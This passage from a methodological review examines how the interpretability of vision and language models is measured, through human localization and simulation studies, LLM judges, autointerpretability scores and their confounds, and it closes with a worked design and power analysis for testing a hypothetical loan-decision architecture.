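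In the localization task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the description task, they wrote what the feature represents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed their checks.

They scored each click by its percentile $p$, the share of the photograph where the feature is less active than at the clicked spot. If $p_\mu$ is the percentile of the photograph's average activity, the score is

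$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If 70 percent of a photograph has below-average activity, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75. A click on a spot with average activity scores 0.5. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks in this photograph would average 0.40.

The descriptions were scored on fit and agreement. Fit is how closely CLIP matches a description to image patches from the places where the feature is most active. A description of an unrelated feature would have a fit of about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

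| Model | Localization | Localization, second heat-map method | Fit | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

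ViT-B beat all four foundation models of about the same size on both tasks. The two models trained on labels had the best fit under CLIP and under each of six alternative scorers, which matters because using CLIP to score a comparison that includes CLIP might be unfair.

The localization result is less secure. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heat-maps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. Its lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP remained large. Colin and colleagues also don't report a control score for people who see no information about the feature and simply click on the main object. That score could well be above 0.5.

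Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores for localization and agreement. But the differences in confidence are too small to clearly favor any model, so the ratings contain little information about which one people understood. A paper that reported only 1–5 ratings would have missed the differences in localization and agreement.

This mainly compares training methods, since ViT-B and the four foundation models share nearly the same architecture. Their localization scores still run from 71 to 86, so a single score for "the vision transformer" would have to cover that whole range. DINOv3, whose training encourages features to respond to small regions, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2. Across the six models, features with more concentrated activity were easier to localize and describe.

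Colin and colleagues tested six models, too few to support their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant, and the correlations with classification and segmentation (outlining objects) were between −0.48 and −0.77. These figures are compatible with the negative relation that Zimmermann and colleagues found in a much larger sample.

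Colin and colleagues ran a pilot study to help decide whether to test many units briefly or a few thoroughly with a limited number of answers. They used the average score of 80 units as their reference and simulated smaller studies by drawing parts of the data 200 times.

| Cheaper study | Typical deviation from its average |
|---|---|
| 10 units, all their answers | 0.029 |
| 30 units, all their answers | 0.014 |
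| 60 units, all their answers | 0.006 |
| 80 units, one answer on one image | 0.038 |
| 80 units, three answers on one image | 0.028 |
| 80 units, one answer on each of ten images | 0.008 |

They concluded that covering more units matters more than testing each unit more carefully. The 0.006 for 60 units is flattering, because those units make up three quarters of the reference itself. For a model with thousands of units, the figure would be about 0.013. But the conclusion also follows from simple statistics. If true scores vary between units with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and single answers vary around a unit's true score with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the average of $m$ answers on each of $n$ units has a standard error of

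$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}$$

When the total number of answers, $nm$, is fixed at 300, only a larger $n$ reduces the error. If $\sigma_b=0.1$ and $\sigma_w=0.3$, ten answers on each of 30 units give a standard error of 0.025, while one answer on each of 300 units gives 0.018. A researcher who wants to know about particular units should still collect several answers on each.

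### Finding errors and making decisions

Researchers can plant a fault to test whether people notice when a model goes wrong, which simulation and unit tests don't show. Kaur and colleagues did this with altered income data. The right answer is known, but there is no fixed chance level, because someone who objects to everything will find every fault. Researchers therefore also need to include sound models or correct predictions. If people flag 80 percent of the faults and 70 percent of the sound cases, they can hardly tell the two apart.

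The most realistic test is to have people make a real decision, such as a medical diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. Suppose doctors are right 70 percent of the time alone, 78 percent with the model's recommendation, and 79 percent when they also see its explanation. The system has added 9 points, but the explanation accounts for only one of them. Researchers should count cases where the model was wrong separately, as Buçinca and colleagues did in their meal experiments. This kind of test is the least useful for finding out why an explanation helped.

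### Thirty students and fifty film reviews

Researchers proposing a new method can run a useful test without a large budget. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) propose AIM, a method that picks out the words that most influenced a text classifier, in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*. They asked 30 university students to infer whether 50 film reviews were positive or negative from only ten key words per review. The key words came from AIM, LIME or a third method, L2X, and the students didn't know which. Students could also answer "neutral / can't decide".

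Students were right 90.1 percent of the time with AIM, 83.0 percent with L2X and 84.1 percent with LIME. These figures leave out "neutral" answers, which Vo and colleagues report separately. Leaving them out favours methods whose words were often uninformative to students, because those failures don't lower the accuracy. The last two columns below include the neutral answers, first as wrong and then as half right, which is the score students would have got by guessing.

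| Method | Accuracy without "neutral" | Share of "neutral" | Accuracy if "neutral" is wrong | Accuracy if "neutral" is half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1% | 8.4% | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 83.0% | 12.2% | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% | 68.0% | 77.6% |

AIM comes first under every rule, so excluding the "neutral" answers didn't create its lead. Counting them increases the lead from 6 points over LIME to between 9 and 15. It also moves L2X from third place to second, ahead of LIME.

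A more serious limitation is that Vo and colleagues used only reviews that the classifier had classified correctly. The classifier's output for these reviews matched the true sentiment, so students could succeed without learning anything about the classifier. A program that picked the most emotional words in each review, without using the classifier, might have done just as well.

The misclassified reviews would have been more revealing. Vo and colleagues show one that mocks a film as "great trash", which the classifier labelled positive. AIM's ten words for this review include "great" three times. A student who saw those words would probably have answered "positive", matching the classifier's prediction even though the review is negative. The same 30 students could have taken a real simulation test if they had been shown equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions and asked, "What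 did the classifier decide?"

### Artificial tasks, shortcuts and large models

Success at an artificial task, such as finding the intruder among five passages, may not carry over to a useful one. The evidence partly supports this concern. In Hase and Bansal's study, prototype explanations helped with counterfactual simulation but not with forward simulation. In the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, testing whether people could predict the AI didn't show which explanations helped them catch its mistakes. However, localization and description ranked the six vision models similarly, with a correlation of 0.84 between localization and fit, although one task involved clicking and the other writing. Both used the same features and pictures, so the agreement is between closely related tasks.

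Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the task closest to their claim. An artificial task is also better for refuting a claim than for proving it. If people can't recognize when a unit is active even after seeing nine examples, it's hard to argue that the unit is clear. But they may fail because of the task. Some of Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples when they made their predictions.

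Controls can catch leaks, elimination and guessing the truth, but people may still pass by knowing what the model does without understanding how it does it. Someone can predict a pocket calculator's answers without knowing anything about its circuits. Heap and colleagues showed that even random language models have recognizable units. The machine score by Zimmermann and colleagues was also above chance for an untrained vision network, apparently because many of its units responded to colours.

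Predicting behaviour is enough for many purposes, and an author can limit the claim to that. Testing a claim about the mechanism requires intervening in it. Paulo and Belrose describe evaluations that change a feature's activity inside a language model and measure how well the feature's description predicts the effect on the output. Unlike an intruder test, such a test can show that a recognizable feature has no effect.

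Nobody could predict a chatbot's exact words, because it can answer in countless ways, while a loan model has only two outputs. Researchers can still ask questions with definite answers, such as whether the chatbot would make the same recommendation if the user were older. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the two-round design, with and without explanations, for language models that explain their own answers, and tests both people and language models as readers. Such a test covers only the kind of question it samples, so a good result for trivia questions wouldn't show that people can anticipate the same model's medical advice.

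The results so far suggest that these tests can work on large language models even when the models' explanations don't help readers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines unusual behaviour and mistakes by language models, the larger of which has 397 billion parameters. Readers saw a conversation, with or without the model's explanation of its behaviour, and judged yes-or-no claims about what the model would do if the input were different. The models' ordinary explanations didn't help. After being trained to explain themselves better, the models gave confident and specific explanations that helped weaker readers but misled stronger ones. All five readers were language models, so the results don't show whether these explanations would help or mislead people.

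## Can a language model do the rating?

Researchers use language models in place of human raters in two ways, both called automated scoring. An LLM judge gives a subjective rating, such as 4 out of 5, much as a person would. An autointerpretability score comes from a test with right and wrong answers. A language model describes what a unit responds to, and researchers check how well the description predicts when the unit is active.

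### Opinions from a language model

Han and colleagues had GPT-4 judge in the role of eight experts, but it had already seen the scores. Later studies are more careful. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 take the role of a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user and rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. The explanations came from five methods applied to four kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and a small neural network.

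For each quality, they estimated how much of the variation in 9,988 ratings was associated with each of these choices. The estimates come from separate analyses and can overlap, so they needn't add up to 100 percent.

| Variation linked to | Ratings of "interpretability" | Ratings of "transparency" |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | 0.7% | 28.3% |
| Explanation method | 13.5% | 81.4% |
| Role given to the judge | 63.0% | 3.7% |

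An author who asked only about interpretability would have found almost no difference between logistic regression and a neural network, but a 1.5-point gap between the developer and the end user. Much of this is explained by the wording of the question, "How understandable is the explanation overall?", since a tidy explanation of an opaque network can deserve a high rating. The transparency question was how clearly the explanation reveals the model's inner workings, and there logistic regression scored 1.6 points higher than the neural network.

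Even the result for transparency may partly reflect the models' reputations, because every prompt named the kind of model. Language models are trained on many texts that call logistic regression transparent and neural networks black boxes, so the name alone could produce some of the gap. Swapping the names in a sample of prompts would show how much.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings with those of 48 people and report a rank correlation of 0.69 across 32 average ratings (four explanations, each rated on eight qualities). Much of this correlation could arise because both people and GPT-5.4 rate some qualities, such as clarity, higher than others regardless of the explanation. For interpretability alone the correlation was 0.63, but with only four explanations, two random orderings would correlate at 0.6 or more about one time in five.

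Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also gave the same prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. On interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with Claude's but only 0.18 with Mistral's, and Claude's and Mistral's ratings were unrelated (−0.02). On transparency, the correlations for all three pairs were between 0.57 and 0.67. The researchers describe the patterns as broadly similar, which is fair for transparency but not for interpretability.

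### Scales, pairs and people's preferences

A larger comparison with people used concept bottleneck models, which classify an image by scoring named concepts, such as "red beak", and then predicting the class from those scores. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) showed people two such models' explanations of the same image and asked which was more useful. Three people judged each of 900 pairs, and all three agreed on only 31 percent of them.

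Five small language models that accept images then scored each explanation separately. The table shows how often the explanation that people preferred got the higher score. A random ranking would be right half the time.

| Scale | Sum of five judges | Best single judge | Worst single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 67.3% | 53.5% | 39.4% |
| 1–7 | 67.3% | 57.6% | 41.4% |
| 1–9 | 70.7% | 63.3% | 45.5% |

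Single judges could fall below 50 percent because ties counted as misses, and a judge using a five-point scale often gives two explanations the same score. The sum of five judges' scores runs from 5 to 25, so it produces fewer ties. Some of the advantage of using five judges may therefore come from the finer scale.

The results don't show that 1–9 is a better scale than 1–5. The percentages match 210 and 200 correct answers out of 297, a difference of ten comparisons. Karadag and colleagues also picked the 1–9 version because it did best on these data, so its 70.7 percent is probably a little high. The figure rose to 83 percent when people were unanimous, though on fewer images.

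Language models did less well when choosing directly between two explanations. Swapping the order changed their preference in 17 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the model, so Karadag and colleagues rely on scores given to each explanation separately. Researchers who want paired preferences from a language model could ask in both orders and count only the answers that stay the same.

The top rating on all three scales requires a "highly faithful" explanation. But the judges saw only the image, the true and predicted classes, and a list of up to five concepts with their weights. They had no other access to the model's computation, so they could judge only whether the concepts seemed plausible for the image.

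### Judges of single features

Raters of single features have an easier task, and LLM judges seem to agree better with people on it. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, proposed a sparse autoencoder that reads whichever layer of a language model matters most for predicting the next word. They had GPT-4o look at the words that activated each feature most strongly and choose one of these anchors:

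- 5: a clear pattern without exceptions.
- 4: a clear pattern with one or two exceptions.
- 3: a clear overall pattern with quite a few exceptions.
- 2: a broad theme without structure.
- 1: no discernible pattern.

A second rater can apply the top three scores by counting, which isn't possible with a scale that runs from "poor" to "excellent". On 100 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave identical scores 91 percent of the time, differed by one point 7 percent of the time, and differed by two points 2 percent of the time. Zeng and colleagues don't correct these figures for chance agreement. If 60 percent of the scores were 5s and most of the rest were 4s, chance agreement would be about 44 percent and kappa about 0.84, which is still high. They also don't say how many annotators took part or whether they had seen GPT-4o's answers.

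ScopeSAE averaged 4.44, compared with 4.15 to 4.25 for the three closest competitors that Zeng and colleagues name. Its lead over the nearest is 0.19 points, while GPT-4o and the annotators differed by an average of 0.11 points per feature, so even a fairly reliable judge can give only limited support for a difference this small. Zeng and colleagues also drew the 100 features for each method only from those that were strongly active in at least four passages. The averages therefore cover only the features that met this condition, which were about 32 percent of ScopeSAE's 16,384 features and about 18 percent of a standard competitor's.

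*From Input to Output* presents DAFI, a program that interprets features. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes an explanation of how the inputs that activate a feature relate to the outputs it promotes. The same model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports that explanation, and DAFI uses the rating to revise it, for up to ten rounds. The share of features that passed the rating criterion and two others rose from 8 to 80 percent.

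Repeated revision could simply produce explanations that DeepSeek scores highly, so it is important to compare its scores with human ratings. The two people who rated 40 features were among the paper's authors, but they hadn't seen DeepSeek's scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those scores, nearly as high as the 0.87 between the two raters. When GPT-5.6-Sol rescored explanations for all 250 features, its correlation with DeepSeek was lower, at 0.65. But the 40 features were deliberately chosen to include a mix of scores, which raises correlations, so the difference doesn't prove that DAFI learned to produce explanations that only DeepSeek rates highly.

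### Testing a description on new text

An autointerpretability score doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of how clear something is. In its simplest form, often called detection, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record where the unit is active.
2. Show a language model the passages that activated the unit most strongly, and have it write a description, such as "verbs about planning".
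3. Set aside other passages, half of which activate the unit and half of which don't.
4. Give a language model only the description and these passages, and ask which ones activate the unit.
5. Compare the answers with the recorded activity.

A unit's score is the fraction of passages the model gets right, so 17 of 20 gives 0.85, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The network's score is the average over many units.

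Two variants use individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. In simulation, the language model predicts how strongly each token activates the unit. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, so random guessing scores zero on average. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the language model predicts whether they fit the description.

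These tests have right answers, but a low score can also come from a poor description or a weak scoring model, and a high score can hide flaws in the description. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that yes-or-no questions don't test whether a description fits a unit's strong activity better than its moderate activity. For 80 artificial features, they compared the correct description with one that swapped the inputs causing high and medium activity. The correct description scored higher for at most 22 features with yes-or-no questions, but for all 80 when the language model ranked three passages by activity.

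### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used an autointerpretability score to compare a new architecture with standard ones. Like SoLU's designers, they hoped to give each neuron one clear meaning. SoLU only shrinks weak values, but the Sparse Transformer keeps the $K$ strongest neurons in a layer and sets the others to zero:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

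Here $V_{\text{in}}\,x$ gives each neuron a value, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and each neuron with a positive value adds its column of $V_{\text{out}}$ to the result. The main model, trained on short children's stories written by GPT-4, has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, of which only eight are active for any token.

The researchers drew 100 neurons at random from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron, then used the description to classify 20 new passages, ten of which activated the neuron.

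| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest standard model | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Standard, equally good at predicting text | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Standard, equally wide | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

GPT-4o-mini was right about 17 times out of 20 for the sparse model and about 12 times out of 20 for the standard model that predicts text equally well. The intervals are far apart, so an unlucky choice of neurons can't explain the difference. The comparison with the equally wide model shows that extra neurons alone account for only a small part of the gain. Korznikov and colleagues describe the rise from 0.605 to 0.866 as a 43 percent improvement. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the sparse model's score is about three and a half times the standard model's.

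The result supports the fairly narrow claim that, in small models trained on simple stories, a language model can describe the neurons of this design much better. Korznikov and colleagues trained all their models from the same random seed, so the table doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs. The test may also be easier for sparse neurons. On average, each one is active for about one token in a thousand, so a passage that doesn't activate it will rarely resemble those that do. A description such as "sounds" could pass even if the neuron responded only to loud noises.

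The score also doesn't show that anyone understands the whole network, which has 40,960 such neurons. Korznikov and colleagues did test some of the model's predictions by setting neurons to zero. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When they kept 11 neurons and set all the others to zero, "eat" retained 95 percent of that probability. They repeated this with 15 other prompts, and in 14 of them 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach the same level, with a median of 12. A person could read a dozen neuron descriptions, but each set explains only one prediction.

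### What would an untrained network score?

The table has no row for an untrained Sparse Transformer. As described earlier, randomized language models, sparse autoencoders and vision networks can all score above chance, sometimes nearly as high as trained ones. One of the studies showing this, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, has the same first author as *Sparse Transformer*.

An untrained Sparse Transformer might score well even though its neurons have learned nothing about language. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and a neuron with random weights responds most strongly to tokens that happen to match those weights. Only eight of 8,192 neurons can be active at once, so each would respond to few tokens, and a description such as "the word 'for'" could score highly. In the explanation of the trained model's "eat" prediction, some first-layer neurons do respond to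 single words such as "for", "something" and "to".

If the untrained network scored 0.80, the design would still make neurons easy to describe, so a claim about the architecture could hold. But only 0.066 of the trained network's 0.866 would come from training, which would greatly weaken a claim that the descriptions reveal what the model has learned. If the untrained network scored 0.55, nearly all of the gain above chance would depend on training. Researchers can add this baseline with little effort, because they only have to skip the training.

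The random network needs the same architecture as the trained one. A random standard network wouldn't have the limit of eight active neurons, so it couldn't show how much of the score comes from that limit.

### How much depends on the scoring set-up

Even a carefully chosen baseline doesn't make scores from different papers comparable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored sparse autoencoder features, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used the language models Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. The table shows how closely the new scores agreed with the old ones, measured by intraclass correlation. Each cell gives Pythia first, then Apertus.

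| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that writes descriptions | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

When new passages were drawn from the same collection of text, the ten features with the best detection or simulation scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as expected by chance. Score changes between collections are harder to interpret, since a feature for computer code may deserve a lower score on encyclopedia articles. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

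The design of the autoencoder explained at most 11 percent of the variation in any score, less than the four choices in the table combined. The largest difference between any two of the three designs was 0.44 standard deviations, in simulation scores on Pythia. The same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably attribute such differences to the architecture if they use only one collection of text and one random draw.

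That conclusion is strongest for small differences and for rankings of single features. Errors from random draws largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of features, but a change of text can move the average itself. On Pythia, mean simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections, while mean detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. The Sparse Transformer's lead of 0.20 over the equally wide model is much larger than that range for detection, so it would probably remain if the text changed, but small leads between sparse autoencoders may well disappear.

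An average also depends on which units it includes. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders and divided each one's features into four groups by their share of the total activity. A language model tried to rank three passages by how strongly they activated a feature. Random guessing would produce the correct ranking one time in six. On average, the model succeeded 61.8 percent of the time for the group with the largest share of activity and 64.1 percent for the others.

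That gap is small, but it can change which architecture scores higher. TopK autoencoders beat gated ones by 64.6 to 60.6 percent on the features with the smallest share of activity, but lost by 59.2 to 60.8 percent on those with the largest share. The autoencoders also differed in how many features were active at once, so Zhang and Wang's figures can't show which design is better. But they show that a random sample of features, which gives rare and dominant ones equal weight, can favour a different design from a sample of the features that contribute most.

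### High scores without the description

Some scoring tests contain clues that make the description unnecessary. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for features of the language model GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their descriptions. In passages that activate a feature, the scoring program marks the tokens with at least 30 percent of the passage's peak activity. In passages that don't, it marks a fixed number of tokens, set to the average number active in the first group. That average includes weakly active tokens, so the inactive passages get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

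A rule can therefore pass the test by counting marks. Chen's rule used the fixed number of marks for each test and labeled a passage "active" whenever its count differed. Across 500 features, its average success rate on active and inactive passages was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. Another rule, which wasn't given that number, reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on a small set of results for another model, Gemma.

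Simulation tests on the same site had a different clue, the position of the peak. The stored passages are 17 tokens long, and activity peaks on the middle token in 91 percent of them. Predicting activity only on that token gave a correlation of 0.73 with the real activity.

van der Ben and colleagues couldn't have found these clues by varying the set-up, because a clue that is present in every version doesn't make the scores vary. Their results and Chen's therefore describe separate problems.

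Chen doesn't show that the language models used the clues. After Chen matched the marks between active and inactive passages, one language model's scores stayed about the same, and so did the one published difference between sparse autoencoders that Chen could rescore. In another test, Chen cut passages at random positions and gave a scoring model either the right description or one from a different feature. The correlation with real activity was 0.33 with the right description and 0.01 with the wrong one, so the descriptions contain information. Chen concludes that one can learn little about a description from the level of these scores, but that no one has shown the published rankings to be wrong.

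The questions in the Sparse Transformer's test are about whole passages, so there may be no marks for a rule to count. Shuffling the descriptions among the neurons would still be a useful control. If the score fell from 0.866 to about 0.5, that would show that the original score depends on the descriptions, as intended.

### What authors still control

Automation fixes some faults of self-rating. GPT-5.4 produced 138,016 ratings for *XAI-Arena*, far more than a team of people could, and anyone with the stored prompts can repeat the rating while the model remains available. Authors can also hide the architecture from an LLM judge by leaving its name out of the prompt, although a distinctive style of explanation might still reveal it. And an autointerpretability score can be low even when a design's authors were sure it was clear.

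A paper's authors still choose the judge, the question and the examples. Someone who wanted a high interpretability rating could try both Claude and Mistral, whose ratings in *XAI-Arena* were unrelated, and report the higher rating. They could also ask whether the explanation is understandable instead of whether it shows how the model works, or rate only the units that pass a filter.

In the rankings by Karadag and colleagues, the top model on every dataset shares at least one author with the benchmark, which can happen even when the benchmark's design choices are honest. On two of the three datasets that model is CaBM, which wasn't among the three models that people compared, so no human preferences support its lead. The ranking is still much easier to check than a self-awarded 4 out of 5, because the images, prompts and anchors are fixed. Another team could show people CaBM's explanations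 beside other models' without naming the models, and see whether people agree with the judges.

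## How should authors test and report the interpretability of a new architecture?

Suppose a team designs TallyNet, an architecture for deciding loan applications. Each hidden unit can use only two of an applicant's details, and the team believes this makes TallyNet's decisions easier to follow than an ordinary network's. The team could rate TallyNet 4 and the ordinary network 2 for interpretability, or it could run a study to test that belief.

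### A complete study

The team first writes down a claim that the study could disprove: after studying 20 explained decisions, bank customers predict a TallyNet model's decisions on new applications better than they predict those of an equally accurate ordinary network. The claim specifies the audience, the task and the comparison. The study then has eight steps.

1. Train five models of each architecture from different seeds, and choose their sizes so that both architectures are about equally accurate. A more accurate model might be easier to predict just because its decisions make more sense.
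2. Publish the plan before collecting any data ("preregistration"). It gives the sample size, the analysis, the reasons for excluding participants, and the result that would make the team drop its claim.
3. Draw 20 applications for study and 100 for testing at random from data that no model has trained on. Nobody may swap a confusing application for a clearer one. Each model approves about half of all applications, so guessing succeeds about half the time.
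4. Use the same display for both architectures. Here, SHAP calculates which three details counted most in each decision, and the same bar chart shows them.
5. Hide the source. Each participant sees one model without its name, and the analyst knows the groups only by letters until the analysis is finished.
6. Recruit bank customers who have no connection to the team, and ask about their technical background. Rong and colleagues warn against testing loan explanations only on computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work.
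7. Give half of each architecture's participants a placebic explanation instead of the bars, such as "The model considered this applicant's details before deciding."
8. Have participants predict ten test applications without explanations, then write down the rule they think the model follows, and only then rate how well they understood it. They learn their scores at the very end, because feedback can change the ratings.

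*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a real, preregistered study with much the same structure. In it, 200 people learned to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted graphs. They had 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it, then gave their ratings. The highlighting covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the region that determined the decision. People did worse at 70 and 55 percent than at 100, but the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive.

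Some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used, so the TallyNet study also asks for a written rule. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations. Both findings come from exploratory analyses of an artificial task, but they are good reasons to collect predictions, written rules and ratings.

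### How many people the study needs

The team wants to be able to detect a difference between 70 and 60 percent correct. It chooses the usual 5 percent significance level and a power of 80 percent, which means that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. If every answer were independent, the number of trials in each group would be

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.7(0.3)+0.6(0.4)\,]}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx 353$$

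But ten answers from one person are not independent, since someone who understands the model will get most of them right. If the correlation between one person's answers is $\rho$ and each person answers $m$ questions, the number of trials must be multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 671 trials, or 68 people.

That figure still depends on several assumptions.

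| Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|
| Independent answers | 36 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 68 |
| Correlation of 0.1, plus variation between applications and between trained models | 85 |
| Correlation of 0.19 | 96 |
| Correlation of 0.1, with a significance level of 0.5 percent | 114 |

The third row assumes that the gap between the architectures varies across applications with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that people's accuracy varies across training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 applications and five models of each architecture, adding 17 people per group compensates for this variation. With only ten applications and one model of each architecture, no number of participants would give 80 percent power, because adding people doesn't reduce the error from an unlucky choice of applications or an unusual training run.

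In the fourth row, half the people work out the model and score 90 percent, while the other half guess. The average is still 70 percent, but the correlation rises to 0.19. Baer and colleagues found something similar. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy evenly.

The last row uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for new causal claims. Those guidelines cover trials that measure what people can do with AI's help, but the same reasoning applies to any surprising result.

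A pilot study can replace some of these guesses. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) used pilot data to simulate its experiment and settled on 55 people in each of five groups, to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends such simulations in general. The researcher generates thousands of simulated datasets with the expected difference and realistic variation between people and items, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it detects the difference.

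Card and colleagues also show how little a typical rating study can detect. They collected 117 comparisons from papers at a 2019 language-technology conference. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. Given the variation in most of their datasets, that design could reliably detect only true differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a 1–5 scale. Small studies that find a significant difference also tend to exaggerate its size.

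Specialists are harder to recruit, and asking each of them more questions helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, each group needs at least 36 people even if they answer hundreds of questions each. Showing every specialist both architectures, in random order, is more efficient. If a person's skill is the same with both, about 32 people in total would be enough by the basic calculation, instead of 136. However, what people learn from the first model may affect how they judge the second.

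### Analysing the answers

The TallyNet team recruits 85 people for each of its four groups, or 340 in total. It analyses whether each answer was correct with a model that allows for several kinds of variation:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{correct})=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2E+\beta_3AE+u_{\text{person}}+v_{\text{application}}+w_{\text{model}}$$

The logit converts a probability into a number without upper or lower limits. $A$ is 1 for TallyNet and 0 for the ordinary network, and $E$ is 1 for real explanations and 0 for placebic ones. The last three terms are random effects. They account for some people being better at the task, some applications being easier and some trained models being more predictable. The team treats the people, applications and models as samples from larger populations, and also lets the difference between the architectures vary from one application to another.

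Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Real explanations | Placebic explanations |
|---|---|---|
| TallyNet | 70% | 61% |
| Ordinary network | 60% | 58% |

People who saw real explanations predicted TallyNet 10 points better than the ordinary network, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 17, so the data support the registered claim. TallyNet's explanations also helped, by 9 points (2 to 16). But the team can't say they helped more than the ordinary network's, because the 7-point difference between the two gains has an interval from about −2 to 16. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between the gains would take roughly twice as many people in every group.

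### Anchors that another rater can use

Some teams will still want a 1–5 score, and its value depends largely on the anchors. Han and colleagues' five-star anchor, "Fully transparent", doesn't tell a rater what to look for. Agree-or-disagree statements have the same problem. In the user study for *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which proposes a new way to explain image classifiers, volunteers judged the statement "There is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction", although they had no way to observe such a relationship. The study also used only images that the models had classified correctly.

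A better anchor describes something the rater did. For the scale below, a rater sees 20 loan applications, each marked to show whether one hidden unit was active, and writes a rule for when the unit is active. Someone else then applies the rule to 20 new applications, half of which activate the unit.

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The rater can't write a rule that another person could apply. |
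| 2 | The rule is right for fewer than 15 of the 20 new applications. |
| 3 | The rule is right for 15 to 17. |
| 4 | The rule is right for at least 18. |
| 5 | The rule is right for at least 18, and also for at least 9 of 10 applications that someone has edited so that the rule gives a different answer. |

Someone guessing would get 15 or more answers right only about 2 percent of the time. The edited applications catch rules that work by coincidence. If applicants with large debts also tend to be young, the rule "active for young applicants" might pass the first test, but it would fail once someone changes only the age. The same scale can also rate a whole model, with "approved" in place of "active".

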